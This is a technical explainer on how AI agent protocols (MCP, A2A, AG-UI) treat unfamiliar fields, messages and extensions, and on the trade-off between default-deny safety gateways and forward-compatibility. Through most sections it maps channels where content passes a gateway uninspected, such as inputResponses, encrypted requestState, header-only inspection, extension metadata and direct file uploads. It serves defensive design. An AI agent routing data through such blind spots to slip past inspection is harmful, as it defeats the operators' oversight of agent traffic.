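# Default-deny versus forward-compatibility as agent protocols acquire new channels

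## What can a receiver do with a message type it does not know?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as a database search or an email, and ordinary software carries it out. To act on anything outside itself, an agent has to exchange messages with other programs, and developers have published several open protocols for these exchanges since late 2024. New versions of the protocols keep adding message types, fields and optional extensions, but the programs at the two ends of a connection seldom upgrade on the same day. As a result, programs regularly receive message types, fields and extensions that their developers didn't know about.

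This becomes a safety problem when some of the software is there to check what agents send and receive. A default-deny policy blocks whatever no one has explicitly allowed, including legitimate upgrades. The competing goal is forward-compatibility, the ability of older software to keep working when newer software sends it something it does not recognize. A safety check can serve that goal by letting unfamiliar material through, but that material then goes unchecked.

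### The parties

A tool protocol links an agent to the tools and data it uses. The main example here is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its specification describes servers that offer tools a model can use to query a database, call an API or run a computation. An agent-to-agent protocol links one agent to another, which may belong to a different company. The Agent2Agent (A2A) specification covers agents that discover each other's capabilities and manage shared tasks without access to each other's internal state. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives a retail example in which an inventory agent detects low stock and notifies an ordering agent, which then places orders with suppliers' agents over A2A.

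The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles: host, client, and server. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. It creates clients, components that each communicate with exactly one server. The full conversation stays with the host, which also enforces security policy and consent.

Clients and servers are endpoints, which act on the messages meant for them. An intermediary is software between two endpoints that routes, inspects or changes their messages. A safety layer is an intermediary, or a library stage inside an application, that enforces a security policy on agent messages. A gateway is a safety layer that runs as a network proxy in front of agents or tool servers. MCP's three roles do not include gateways, although its rules for HTTP, the web's transport protocol, provide for them along the route.

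### One message, part by part

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a small format that the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) designed for calling procedures in another program. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives an example request to a weather tool. The table lists the parts of that request and its possible replies. The metadata row follows the fuller version of the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, which specifies how MCP messages are sent over the web.

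| Part | Content in the weather example | Function |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | The number 2 | The reply repeats it, so that the client can match the two |
| `method` | `tools/call` | Names the operation |
| `params` | The tool `get_weather`, with New York as the location | Parameters: the input to the operation |
| `_meta`, inside `params` | Protocol version, the client's name, its capabilities | Metadata about the request |
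| `result`, in the reply | A line of text with the temperature and cloud cover | The outcome, if the call succeeds |
| `error`, in the reply | A numeric code and a short message such as "Unknown tool" | The reason, if the call fails |

A reply contains either a result or an error, but not both. In MCP, faults in the structure of a request come back as errors of the kind in the table, while faults found inside a tool, such as a date in the past, come back as ordinary results with a failure flag. Clients should show the flagged results to the language model, which can often correct itself and retry. They may also show it the structural errors, though it is less likely to recover from those.

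Another kind of message, the notification, has no `id`. An MCP server can send one to announce that its list of tools has changed. The receiver must not reply, and the JSON-RPC Working Group accepted that the sender would therefore never learn of any error.

Each of these parts is a channel, a place in the protocol that can carry content, and any of them can contain something the receiver does not recognize. JSON-RPC covers one such case with a standard error code, "Method not found", which a server can return when it receives a request for a method it lacks. The format has no rule for an extra field inside a familiar method. Koebler (2007), in *JSON-RPC 1.2 proposal*, recommended that implementations accept input liberally, but a few paragraphs later allowed a server to reject any request it did not completely understand, "e.g. because of additional members". Version 2.0 included neither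 provision, so each protocol built on JSON-RPC needs its own rule.

### Five responses to one unfamiliar field

A receiver can *reject* the message and return an error, *drop* it without notifying the sender, *strip* out the unknown part and process or forward the rest, *pass* everything along unchanged, or *hold* the message until a person or a slower check has reviewed it. Stripping only makes sense when the unknown element is one part of the message, because removing an unknown method leaves nothing useful.

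MCP's July 2026 revision has a real field on which to try these out. A server that needs more information in the middle of a tool call may now return a result of type `input_required`. The client collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer in a field named `inputResponses`. In the specification's example, the server requests a GitHub username and the field contains "octocat". In versions up to November 2025, the server sent the client a separate request instead, so a gateway written for those versions has no code for `inputResponses`. Suppose that this gateway scans the `arguments` of every tool call for confidential data. Suppose also that it lets through the new version number and the new result type, which a real gateway would encounter first.

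If the gateway rejects the repeated call, the client gets an error and the server gets nothing, so no unchecked content gets through. But until someone updates the gateway, nobody behind it can complete that tool call, or a call to any other tool that requires an answer from the user. The error includes a message, so a developer can trace the failure. However, if the gateway returns a structural error rather than a flagged result, the agent has little information to help it find another way to do the task.

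Dropping the call gives the same protection but a worse failure, because the client waits for a reply that will not come. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to set timeouts on tool calls, which end the wait, but the client can't tell a dropped call from a slow network or a crashed server. Dropping a notification is worse still, because neither endpoint can tell that a message is missing. If the gateway drops the server's announcement of a changed tool list, the client keeps using the old list, perhaps until its cached copy expires.

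Stripping may be a good compromise for a decorative field, but here it produces a loop. The server receives a well-formed tool call with no username. MCP is stateless, which in the Model Context Protocol specification means that a server handles each request independently of earlier ones. The server therefore cannot distinguish the stripped call from a first attempt. It requests the username again, the user types it again, and the gateway removes it again.

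Stripping an unknown field can cause worse problems than a loop. If a new field makes a payment tool simulate a transfer instead of executing it, a gateway that strips the field causes a real payment. Stripping can also cause a request to be rejected. MCP has clients copy certain body fields into HTTP headers, the labelled lines that precede the body of a web message, and a server that reads the body must refuse a request in which the two disagree. If a gateway removes such a field from only one place, the server rejects the request later, and with a more confusing error, than the gateway would have.

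If the gateway passes the call unchanged, the server gets the username and completes the task. The new feature is available as soon as both endpoints support it, and the gateway's operator doesn't have to do anything. But the gateway scans only `arguments`, and a user's free text can also travel in `inputResponses`. Confidential data that the gateway would have caught in the first field goes through in the second, and the gateway's log still records that the call passed inspection.

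In principle, holding the call for review avoids both outcomes. It fits MCP's advice that a human should always be able to deny a tool call and that clients should show users a tool's inputs before sending them. The idea is also old. A 1975 paper on computer security used the word "prescript" for a rule that makes room for human judgment before access. In practice, the client's timeout may expire before the reviewer gets to the message, and the reviewer has to make sense of a field that the gateway's developers had never seen. New fields also tend to arrive with a software update, so the first odd message may come with thousands like it. Reviewers then either fall behind, which amounts to blocking, or approve everything by habit.

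### Why "ignore" means two things

Ignoring an unknown field means something different for a gateway than for an endpoint. If a server's code never reads a field, the field's content has no effect, though the sender may not get the feature it wanted. This is why protocol designers often impose a must-ignore rule, which requires a receiver to skip content it does not recognise and process the rest. For an endpoint, the rule is usually easy to follow and fairly safe.

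Ignoring an unknown field is usually safe, but some fields change the meaning of everything around them. If an old server ignores the field that marks a payment as simulated, it makes the transfer, just as it would if a gateway had stripped the field. MCP makes an exception for this sort of field. A client that finds an unknown value in `resultType`, which determines how to read the rest of a result, must treat the result as invalid. The other exception is specific to agents. A client may have no code for some part of a tool's result and still paste the whole result into the language model's context. The client's code ignores the unfamiliar part, but that part can still affect what the model does.

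A gateway that ignores a field still forwards it unless it takes some further action. Under MCP's transport rules, an intermediate server that does not recognise one of the protocol's custom parameter headers must forward the header and otherwise ignore it, as the general HTTP standard requires. This is sensible for routing, but a gateway acting as a security check would be passing the unrecognised header to another program, possibly one that has been upgraded more recently and can act on it.

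A gateway can also miss something because it never reads it. MCP copies fields into headers so that intermediaries can route and inspect requests without parsing the body. In the GitHub example, the standard headers contain the method and the tool name, which are the same on both attempts. A gateway that reads only headers would see two ordinary calls to a weather tool and would not detect the username at all.

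A server's developers know what their program is meant to do and have to judge whether it can still do it without the part it does not understand, while a gateway's developers have to predict how somebody else's program will handle that part, often without knowing which version it runs. Many gateway developers have chosen to refuse what their program does not recognize. According to a later document from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, some deployments explicitly prohibit unknown capabilities, especially where they are meant to give security guarantees, as firewalls are.

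One program can be in both positions. An MCP host is an endpoint that runs tools for its user, and MCP also puts security policy there, so the host may reasonably ignore an unknown field in one part of its code and reject it in another.

### Two principles in their original wording

Engineers who argue for tolerance usually appeal to the robustness principle. The RFC Editor's *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), edited by Jon Postel, gives it as advice to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept". The RFC Editor's companion *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), from the same month, clarifies that being liberal means software should accept any packet it can interpret and "not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear".

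That is advice about sloppy input, and it does not obviously extend to input whose meaning the receiver cannot know. The 1980 texts hardly addressed unknown input. The TCP document required every implementation to support all of the protocol's options, and the Internet Protocol document required every implementation to be able to parse every option.

Braden (1989) extended the robustness principle to unknown values in *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, which compiled the rules for machines at the ends of a connection. The relevant passage, available as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle*, also changed "do" to the now familiar "send". Braden tells programmers to assume that any list of values in a specification is incomplete. If a protocol defines four error codes, software that receives a fifth might log it but must not fail. This is forward-compatibility, though the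 passage does not use the term. Braden also advises programmers to assume a network full of malevolent senders, a warning that people who quote the principle tend to leave out. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, later distinguished planned extension from general tolerance of unexpected input, and criticised the latter.

The case for refusal has an older basis in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of these, fail-safe defaults, begins "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The default is no access, and the mechanism identifies the conditions under which access is allowed. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

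Saltzer and Schroeder's reasons for refusing access by default concern mistakes more than attackers. They argued that the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought, and that refusal is the safer default for those objects. A mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Another of their eight principles, complete mediation, is that every access to every object must be checked, and a gateway that forwards fields it never parsed clearly does not meet it. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and thought that a design that violates one should be reviewed carefully to see whether the problem is real.

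The argument from mistakes fits agent gateways well, but it assumes that refusals are easy to notice. If a gateway rejects `inputResponses` with a clear error, its operator will probably hear about it within the day. A gateway that silently drops a notification, or strips a field and forwards the rest, is also refusing by default, but its mistakes can stay hidden for as long as those of a gateway that lets everything through.

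## What new channels have agent protocols gained since 2024?

The `inputResponses` field is one of dozens of changes to MCP since its first version, dated 5 November 2024. MCP's maintainers name versions by date and have published four revisions, in March, June and November 2025 and on 28 July 2026. A2A was first released in April 2025 and reached version 1.0 in March 2026.

Some of these changes created new channels, and others moved existing content to a new place. A move can cause a gateway more trouble than an addition, because the gateway's inspection rules keep running without errors and find nothing. (An inspection rule ties a check to a place in a message, as in "scan the `arguments` of every `tools/call`".)

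### The three revisions of 2025

The first version of MCP let a server offer tools, readable data (called resources) and prompt templates. A server could also send requests to the client, such as a request for the client's language model to write something (called sampling). Results could contain text and images.

Each revision has an official changelog: Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for March, a second *Key Changes* (2025) for June, and Model Context Protocol (2025) for November. The table lists the changes that matter most for inspection and how each affects a rule written for the previous revision.

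| Revision | Change | What an older rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A new web transport, Streamable HTTP, replaces the original one | All traffic at the new address, if the rule covers only the old ones |
| March 2025 | Batching, which packs several messages into one array | The whole array, if the rule expects one message at a time |
| March 2025 | Audio in results, and a text field in progress notifications | Speech, and any text in the status updates |
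| June 2025 | Structured tool output | Data outside the list of text and images that earlier results used |
| June 2025 | Links to resources in tool results | The linked data, which the client fetches separately |
| June 2025 | Elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information | The server's question and the user's answer |
| June 2025 | A display title next to each tool's name | The name that a person sees |
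| November 2025 | Elicitation through a web page | The user's answer, which no longer passes through MCP |
| November 2025 | Tools inside sampling requests | Tool definitions and calls outside the usual tool messages |
| November 2025 | Experimental tasks, for long-running work | The outcome of a call, which arrives later in reply to a different method |
| November 2025 | Icons for tools, resources and prompts | Image addresses and embedded image data |

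The March revision added batching and the June revision removed it twelve weeks later, so a gateway team that had added array unpacking to its parser soon needed that code only for clients still on the March version.

Some of the changes made inspection easier or served a security purpose. From June 2025, clients had to name the protocol version in an HTTP header on every request after the opening exchange, which let a gateway choose the right set of rules. Elicitation through a web page deliberately hides the user's answer from gateways. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals lists it as "URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions".

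### The revision of July 2026

The release candidate announcement described the next version of MCP as the largest revision since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The main aim of the new version was to make MCP stateless, so that any copy of a server can answer any request and operators can spread the load over many machines. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts monthly downloads of the main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, at close to half a billion. The July changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, lists nine major changes, most of which affect where a gateway has to look.

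**Handshake and sessions.** In earlier versions, a client opened with an `initialize` request, and the client and server exchanged their versions and capabilities. The server could then assign a session ID, which the client repeated in a header. A gateway could read the declarations once and apply them to the rest of the session. The July revision removed the handshake and the session ID, and every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in `_meta`. A rule triggered by `initialize` therefore never runs, and logs, rate limits and approvals can no longer be keyed to the session ID.

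The server's capabilities are now harder to observe. A client can request them with a new method, `server/discover`, but doesn't have to, so a gateway may handle many calls without receiving that information. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns against relying on the self-reported client name and version in `_meta` for security decisions.

A server can still keep state between calls by issuing an identifier, called a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. Soria Parra and Delimarsky prefer this to hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. But the closest thing a gateway now has to a session ID is one argument among many, with a name chosen by the server's developer.

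Old and new traffic can also share an address. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) allows a "dual-era" server to handle both. If a new client contacts an old server, the server may reject the request, not respond, or process it under the old rules. The protocol's TypeScript SDK documentation warns developers who build tools to classify traffic that new-style metadata does not prove that the two sides agreed on the new version, because a client that ends up using the old version may have first sent one new-style request as a test.

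**Requests from the server.** Servers now put sampling and elicitation requests in a result field named `inputRequests`, which can hold several at once. Previously, they sent these requests separately, each type with its own method name, and the client answered with an ordinary JSON-RPC response. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes this as a breaking change. In the specification's example, the server asks for the GitHub username and, in the same result, asks the client's model for the capital of France.

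A rule that looks for incoming messages with the method `sampling/createMessage` therefore finds none, although the method name still appears nested inside a result. This matters most for sampling, because a sampling request can include a system prompt, in which the server writes instructions for the client's model. A rule that scans the client's JSON-RPC responses also finds nothing, since clients no longer send them over HTTP. The repeated call also needs a new `id`, so a gateway that matches messages by `id` records two unrelated tool calls.

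The same mechanism adds a channel that a gateway may be unable to read. A server can attach a string called `requestState` to its result, and the client must return it unchanged without looking inside. The server can then resume the task without having stored anything. The server may encrypt the string so that only it can read the contents. The specification requires the server to treat the returned string as if an attacker controlled it, which protects the server but doesn't help a gateway detect confidential data.

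The specification allows only tool calls, prompt requests and resource reads to return a request for input, and the server may request only the kinds of input that the client has declared it supports.

**Notifications.** A client used to receive a server's notifications by opening a standing stream with an HTTP GET request, and it subscribed to individual resources with `resources/subscribe`. Under the July revision, it sends one `subscriptions/listen` request and receives notifications through the response, which stays open. Rules written for the GET stream or `resources/subscribe` no longer match anything, and a gateway that scans only complete responses may wait days to scan this one.

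The new stream suits a default-deny policy better than the old one in one respect. The client chooses from four kinds of notification (changes to the lists of tools, prompts or resources, and updates to named resources), and Model Context Protocol forbids the server from sending any kind the client did not request. The old stream could carry requests from the server as well as notifications.

**Headers.** The July revision introduced headers that copy the method and tool name. A server can also mark individual tool parameters to be copied into headers. In an example from the Model Context Protocol proposal, a server marks the `region` parameter of a database tool, and the client adds the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`.

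Rules that read the body still work, because the body keeps the original values. But a proxy that permits only a 2025 list of headers will remove the new ones, causing the server to reject the request. Rules that compare header text can also fail on names with non-ASCII characters, which clients must encode in Base64. The headers also expose tool parameters to proxies and logging systems, so the proposal tells developers not to mark passwords or personal data for inclusion in headers.

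Soria Parra and Delimarsky wrote that gateways can now "route and authorize on headers directly". Under the proposal, however, an intermediary must not trust the copied parameters for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced their values. A gateway can use a region header to choose a data centre, but it must check separately that the user is entitled to the data there.

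The November 2025 version let a client start a long job, called a task, and collect the outcome later with `tasks/result`. The July revision redesigned tasks and moved them from the core protocol to an extension. Clients now check progress with `tasks/get` and can send more input to a running task with `tasks/update`. A rule that scans replies to `tasks/result` therefore finds nothing, and a rule that scans only tool calls misses whatever a user adds through `tasks/update`. A server may also turn a call into a task without being asked, so a gateway can't tell from the request whether the reply will contain the outcome.

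Smaller changes have similar effects. Structured tool output may now be any JSON value, so a rule that expects named fields may instead receive a list or a bare string. If a response stream breaks, the client has to resend its request under a new `id`, so the gateway's log shows two calls where the user wanted one.

### How MCP extensions work

Tasks became an extension under a framework that *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) set out as SEP-2133. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the formal route for changing MCP. An extension is an optional, separately specified addition to the protocol. Its identifier has a prefix and a name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`. Outside developers use a domain name they own as the prefix, so that two companies don't pick the same identifier by accident.

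Alexander distinguished official extensions from experimental ones. An official extension needs a working implementation in an official SDK and approval from MCP's core maintainers. An experimental one needs only a maintainer to create it and a working group or interest group to look after it. Companies can also publish extensions without involving MCP's maintainers.

Once an official extension is approved, its maintainers can change it without another core review. Alexander's reason was that a core review often takes months. SDKs must keep extensions off until a developer turns them on, to protect developers who don't want them.

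According to *Extensions*, a page in Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation, a server extension can add tools, resources and request methods, and can wrap existing tool calls. A client extension can accept new forms of result and receive a vendor's own notifications. MCP Apps, the best-known example, lets a server return an interactive web page, such as a form or a filterable chart, instead of plain data. It became the first official extension in January 2026, and Model Context Protocol lists ChatGPT, Claude and VS Code among the programs that support it.

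An introduction to extensions on the same project's blog describes them as "strictly additive". During capability negotiation, the client and server state which optional features they support. Either one skips any extension it doesn't recognise, and everything else keeps working. This reasoning holds for clients and servers but not for gateways, which take no part in the negotiation. If the client and server both support MCP Apps, they start exchanging web pages whether or not the gateway between them has a rule for web pages.

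A gateway can read the negotiation, but the negotiation includes only the extension's name and settings. Alexander acknowledged that SEP-2133 gives extensions no way to advertise how they modify the schema, the formal description of which fields a message may contain. He left this out, along with dependencies between extensions, to get a simple structure working first. Software therefore cannot determine from an extension's identifier which new fields or methods it adds, so a person has to read the extension's specification and write the rules.

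An extension's identifier has also become less informative. Alexander required a new identifier for every breaking change, so a gateway with a list of approved identifiers would have detected one. SEP-3392, a proposal from September 2026, reversed this. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension now normally keeps its identifier through a breaking change. Extensions pass through experimental, beta and stable stages. An experimental or beta extension should signal a breaking change with a revision label in its settings, while a stable extension's behaviour depends on the core protocol version in use. A gateway that checks only identifiers can therefore approve one design and later let through a different one under the same identifier.

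Many clients and servers also negotiated extensions before the core protocol provided for them. Under the November 2025 version and earlier ones, they used a capabilities field that was not in the published schemas. MCP Apps launched six months before the July revision added the field. In early 2026, a gateway that strictly enforced the official schema would have had to reject a field that leading products were already sending.

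### A2A and the extensions built on it

In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reports that almost everything in the 2025 A2A guides, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. Google released the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and in August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

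Every A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. In version 0.3, the card gave one main web address. Version 1.0 replaced this with a list of interfaces, which can offer the same agent over JSON-RPC, plain HTTP with JSON, and gRPC, a compact binary format. An official sample agent lists six interfaces, one for each format in each version. An inspection rule that parses only JSON-RPC misses the same conversation when a client chooses gRPC.

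Version 1.0 also dropped the label that marked each part of a message as text, a file or data, so rules that depend on the label no longer match version 1.0 traffic. An agent can also send updates to a web address that the client has registered. These updates arrive on a separate connection, so they bypass a gateway that handles only the client's outgoing requests.

A2A has its own extensions, which can add message data, methods or task states. Two prominent extensions, one for payments and one for user interfaces, put their content in A2A's ordinary data parts.

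The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents buy things for people. In version 0.1, an agent sends a "mandate", a structured record of what the user wants or has agreed to pay. One example asks for "cool red shoes in my size" and states that the user doesn't need to confirm the cart. A later message authorises a card payment of 120 dollars. A gateway that reads only the text parts of A2A messages misses both. Some of these messages may also include a `risk_data` field whose content each implementer defines, so even a gateway that fully supports AP2 can't know its format in advance.

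A2UI is a format in which an agent describes buttons, forms and other interface elements for an application to display. An A2A client can switch an extension on by naming it in an HTTP header, but A2UI's *v1.0 A2A Extension* makes this step optional. An application can instead announce its support in a message's metadata, and the agent then replies with data parts labelled as A2UI. In that case, a gateway that checks only the header treats the extension as off while interfaces pass through. The A2UI document also uses the header name `X-A2A-Extensions`, whereas A2A registered `A2A-Extensions` for version 1.0, according to Ghumare.

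User data can also travel in the metadata. When one A2UI option is on, the application attaches the interface's current contents to every message it sends. In the documentation's example, those contents include an email address, while the visible text of the message is only "Submit the form."

### The pace from here

MCP versions have so far been released between twelve weeks and eight months apart. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced in November that the project would publish two releases a year, normally on the last Tuesday of March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027. In a regular cycle, no features will be added to the specification in the last two and a half months before release, and test versions of the main SDKs will come out a month into that period. Gateway developers can use the same period to update their rules, although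 the schedule does not mention these developers.

The July revision also introduced a minimum of twelve months between marking a feature as deprecated and removing it. This minimum did not apply to the handshake, the session ID and the old form of server requests, which the same revision removed outright. The policy covers only Model Context Protocol's core specification, so extensions can change on other terms. It also helps people who want old features removed, since the Model Context Protocol proposal for the policy reports that large implementers had called indefinite support for past versions "corrosive tech debt". Until clients and servers drop the old versions, a gateway needs rules for both old and new ones.

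Sampling is among the features now marked for removal. Its twelve-month deprecation period ends in July 2027, so September 2027's regular release is the first that could drop it. The maintainers advise server developers to call a model provider directly instead. A server that does this sends its prompts to the provider over a separate connection, so they no longer pass through an MCP gateway.

More channels are on the way. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, includes events that a server starts on its own, for example by calling a web address that belongs to the client. An official extension for subscribing to events in other systems followed in October. The roadmap also includes moving tasks back into the core specification. Under the extension rules, a feature that joins the core works whether or not anyone advertises its old identifier. A gateway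 that recognises tasks by that identifier would then need another new rule, the third arrangement for tasks since November 2025.

*Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) described the newest proposal, a draft extension for transferring files, on 10 November. To save a large PDF, for example, a client first sends only the file's name, type and size. If the server accepts, it returns a new result type, `upload_required`, and the client uploads the file directly to storage. Delimarsky and St. Charles expected the extension to become stable before the end of the year. That is ambitious, because the lifecycle rules require two independent reference implementations and the draft had none in November.

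With this design, the model and the MCP server don't have to handle files of 40 megabytes or more, and the server can refuse a file before the upload starts. Small files can still travel inside the tool call. For a large file, a gateway on the MCP connection can inspect only the file's description and, if the tool requires it, a digital fingerprint.

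## What do the agent protocols require clients and servers to do with unknown content?

Four agent protocols have published or proposed rules for how an older client or server should handle these additions. MCP and A2A have published rules. AG-UI, which streams an agent's events to a user-facing application, has a detailed draft. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to client applications such as code editors, has a short rule in version 1 and a broader proposal for version 2.

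The rules use the standard keywords MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that developers may depart from with good reason. Two implementations can therefore both comply with a protocol and still treat the same unknown content differently.

### Unknown methods and versions

The protocols agree most about requests. When the receiver lacks the method, A2A and Model Context Protocol both use JSON-RPC's standard error codes.

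Unsupported versions also lead to an error. An MCP server must list the versions it supports in that error, even if its developer knows about the requested version and chose not to support it. The client should then retry with a version both sides support, or show the user an error. A2A has a similar error. In its specification's example, a client asks for version 0.5 and learns that the agent supports only 0.3.

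A2A agents must treat a request with no version header as version 0.3, which keeps the oldest clients working. Ghumare's guide, on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, lists this as one of two details that "cost people a day each", because the default is not the latest version. A2A also advises clients that need the newest features to request a specific version and avoid automatic fallback, which could remove functionality unnoticed.

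Some MCP clients support both the July 2026 revision and the older versions that open with a handshake. Over HTTP, such a client starts with a new-style request. If the reply is an error that the new revision defines, the client treats the server as new. If the reply is any other HTTP error in the 400 range, the client treats the server as old and starts again with `initialize`. It should also store that result for later requests. This works well when the client and server connect directly, but if a gateway blocks the new-style request and returns its own error page, the client may treat the server as old and switch to the old protocol even if the server supports the new one.

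A client that supports only the older versions can't switch to the new revision. A server that supports only the new revision should therefore list the versions it supports in the error it returns, since that message may be the only explanation the client can show its user.

### Unsupported extensions

If only one party to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) connection supports an extension, that party must either revert to core protocol behaviour or reject the request with an error. This makes sense, because developers can't write code to handle an extension they have never heard of. Which response applies depends on the extension, whose specification should document the expected fallback. For example, a server that supports MCP Apps could send plain data to a client that can't display the app's web page.

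MCP has a stricter rule for the optional features of the core protocol. A server must not rely on a capability that the client has not declared. If a request needs an undeclared capability, the server must return an error that lists the missing capabilities.

A2A extensions are inactive unless a client asks for them. According to the 2025 version of A2A's extensions page, this default means that clients that don't know about an extension don't have to handle its data. The agent lists the extensions it supports in its agent card, and the client names the ones it wants in a header. According to A2A's guide to extensions, the agent can ignore any it does not support, and its response should list the ones it activated. If the client asks for version 2 of an extension and the agent has only version 1, the agent should ignore the request for that extension. It must not substitute version 1, because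 the client's code depends on the version it named.

An agent can also mark an extension in its card as `required`. The agent must then return an error to any client that has not declared support for that extension. A2A's usual example is an extension for signing messages, which would serve no purpose if the agent accepted unsigned messages from older clients. The guide recommends the flag only for extensions that are fundamental to the agent's function and security, since it shuts out every client that has not been updated. Agents shouldn't use it for extensions that only add information to the card.

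Only the agent can set this flag. A client that depends on an extension has no equivalent way to make the agent refuse the request. If the simulated payment discussed earlier were an A2A extension, an agent that did not support it should ignore the extension and proceed, so it would make a real payment. The client would find out from the list of active extensions in the response. A client could avoid this by reading the agent card first, as A2A recommends. Some older standards instead let the sender mark an element as one the receiver must understand.

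A2A also requires extensions to put their data in a `metadata` map, each under its own key. In one example, a message with the text "Find restaurants near me" carries the user's latitude and longitude in its metadata. Extensions may not add fields to the core data structures or values to the core enums (an enum is a fixed list of allowed values, such as the states of a task), because clients and agents validate those types and would reject the additions. An extension that wants a new task state, such as "generating image", has to attach it as metadata to an existing state, such as "working".

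This arrangement protects old software from validation errors, but it also means that an old agent receives unfamiliar data in a field it recognises, so a rule about unrecognised fields does not cover that data. A2A requires developers to validate extension data rigorously and treat it as untrusted, but an agent that does not support the extension has no schema to validate the data against.

### What MCP leaves open

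MCP's strictest rule for unknown content is that clients must treat a result with an unknown `resultType` as invalid. The accepted values are the core ones plus those of any extensions the client has advertised. A client that has not advertised the draft file-transfer extension must therefore treat `upload_required` as invalid. If the field is absent, the client must assume the result is complete, because servers from before July 2026 never send it.

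Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, which defines the base protocol, has no rule for unknown notifications, content types or keys in `_meta`.

The missing rule for notifications matters because the receiver can't answer with an error. It can ignore an unfamiliar notification, log it or close the connection, and the *Overview* contains no guidance on which to choose. Under version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol, implementations should ignore notifications they do not recognise. This rule does not cover requests, which need an answer.

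In the July 2026 schema, the base definitions of the Model Context Protocol allow any additional key in a request's parameters and in its result. An extra field therefore does not make a message malformed at this level, although the definition of a particular method may be narrower. Allowing the field does not specify how the receiver should handle it, so one developer may reasonably delete an unknown field, another may store it, and a third may pass it to the language model.

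In MCP, `_meta` keys follow the same prefix scheme as extension identifiers, and MCP reserves any prefix whose second part is `mcp` or `modelcontextprotocol`. A developer who finds an unknown key in a log can therefore usually tell whose documentation to read, but the name does not show whether the key is safe to ignore.

MCP is much closer to default-deny where unfamiliar content could run as code. A server can attach icons to its tools, and SVG, one of the permitted image formats, can contain JavaScript. Clients have to check each icon's actual file type, reject unknown types and keep a strict list of allowed ones. Under MCP, a schema that defines a tool's inputs should also be rejected if it depends on an outside document that the software can't load, "rather than silently treated as permissive". Treating it as permissive would let through inputs that the missing rules might have excluded.

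### Removing unknown events and fields

AG-UI has the most detailed rules for unknown content. They describe how version 1.0 is intended to behave. In early September 2026 they were still a draft, marked "not yet ratified" and subject to change.

Under the draft, a consumer (usually the user-facing application) must not abort the run when it receives an event of an unknown type or a known event with an unknown property. But if a property that the protocol describes has an invalid value, the consumer must fail the run and must not repair or ignore the value.

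AG-UI treats these two cases differently because they likely have different causes. An unknown event type probably comes from a newer sender, so the older consumer has no basis for calling it invalid. A `messageId` that contains a number instead of text is a bug in any version. If a consumer silently converts the number to text, the bug stays hidden until it causes a failure that is harder to trace.

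A consumer that survives unknown material must still keep it away from application code. It drops an event of an unknown type and strips an unknown property from an otherwise valid event. In both cases it should log a warning that names what it removed. Stripping also applies to nested values, and how much the consumer removes depends on the position of the unknown value:

- If the field is optional, the consumer removes that field and keeps everything around it.
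- If the field is required, the consumer removes the whole value that contains it.
- If the unknown value is an item in a list, the consumer removes the item and keeps the list.

The second rule prevents a new feature from causing a fatal error. Suppose a message contains a video with a new kind of source. If the consumer removed only the source, the video would lack a required field, and the validator would fail the run. The consumer therefore removes the whole video and delivers the rest of the message.

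The one exception to stripping is an object that the schema deliberately leaves open, where the consumer must keep members it does not recognise. This applies to JSON Patch, a standard format for describing edits to a document, because its own rules tell software to ignore extra members. Stripping them would delete valid data.

The order of processing is important because many applications install middleware, software that translates, observes or rewrites the event stream. AG-UI requires this order:

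1. A built-in translator converts event formats that the protocol has retired.
2. The developer's middleware runs.
3. The enforcement stage removes unknown material and fails the run on malformed values.
4. A verification stage checks the sequence, for example that each message opens before it continues.
5. Application code receives the events.

AG-UI requires enforcement to run after the translators, because running it first would strip the old or unfamiliar formats they exist to convert, and the application would lose that data for good. Enforcement must also run before application code, which would otherwise see the unknown material. This order applies on every path, including when a client reconnects or replays old events, and AG-UI describes a path that skips enforcement as "a hole in the guarantee, not an optimisation".

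If a developer installs a safety check as middleware, the check receives unknown material before enforcement removes it, so it can log or inspect that material. But other middleware may run after the check and translate the material into a recognised event, which then reaches the application in a form the check never received.

AG-UI allows one departure from the order, and this departure can lose data without a warning. A producer may send a message in a short form called a chunk, which the consumer expands into separate start, content and end events. If middleware needs the full form, the chain can expand chunks early. The expanded events contain only what the protocol defines, so early expansion drops any unknown field on the chunk before enforcement can report it. The consumer must still reject a chunk with a malformed known value.

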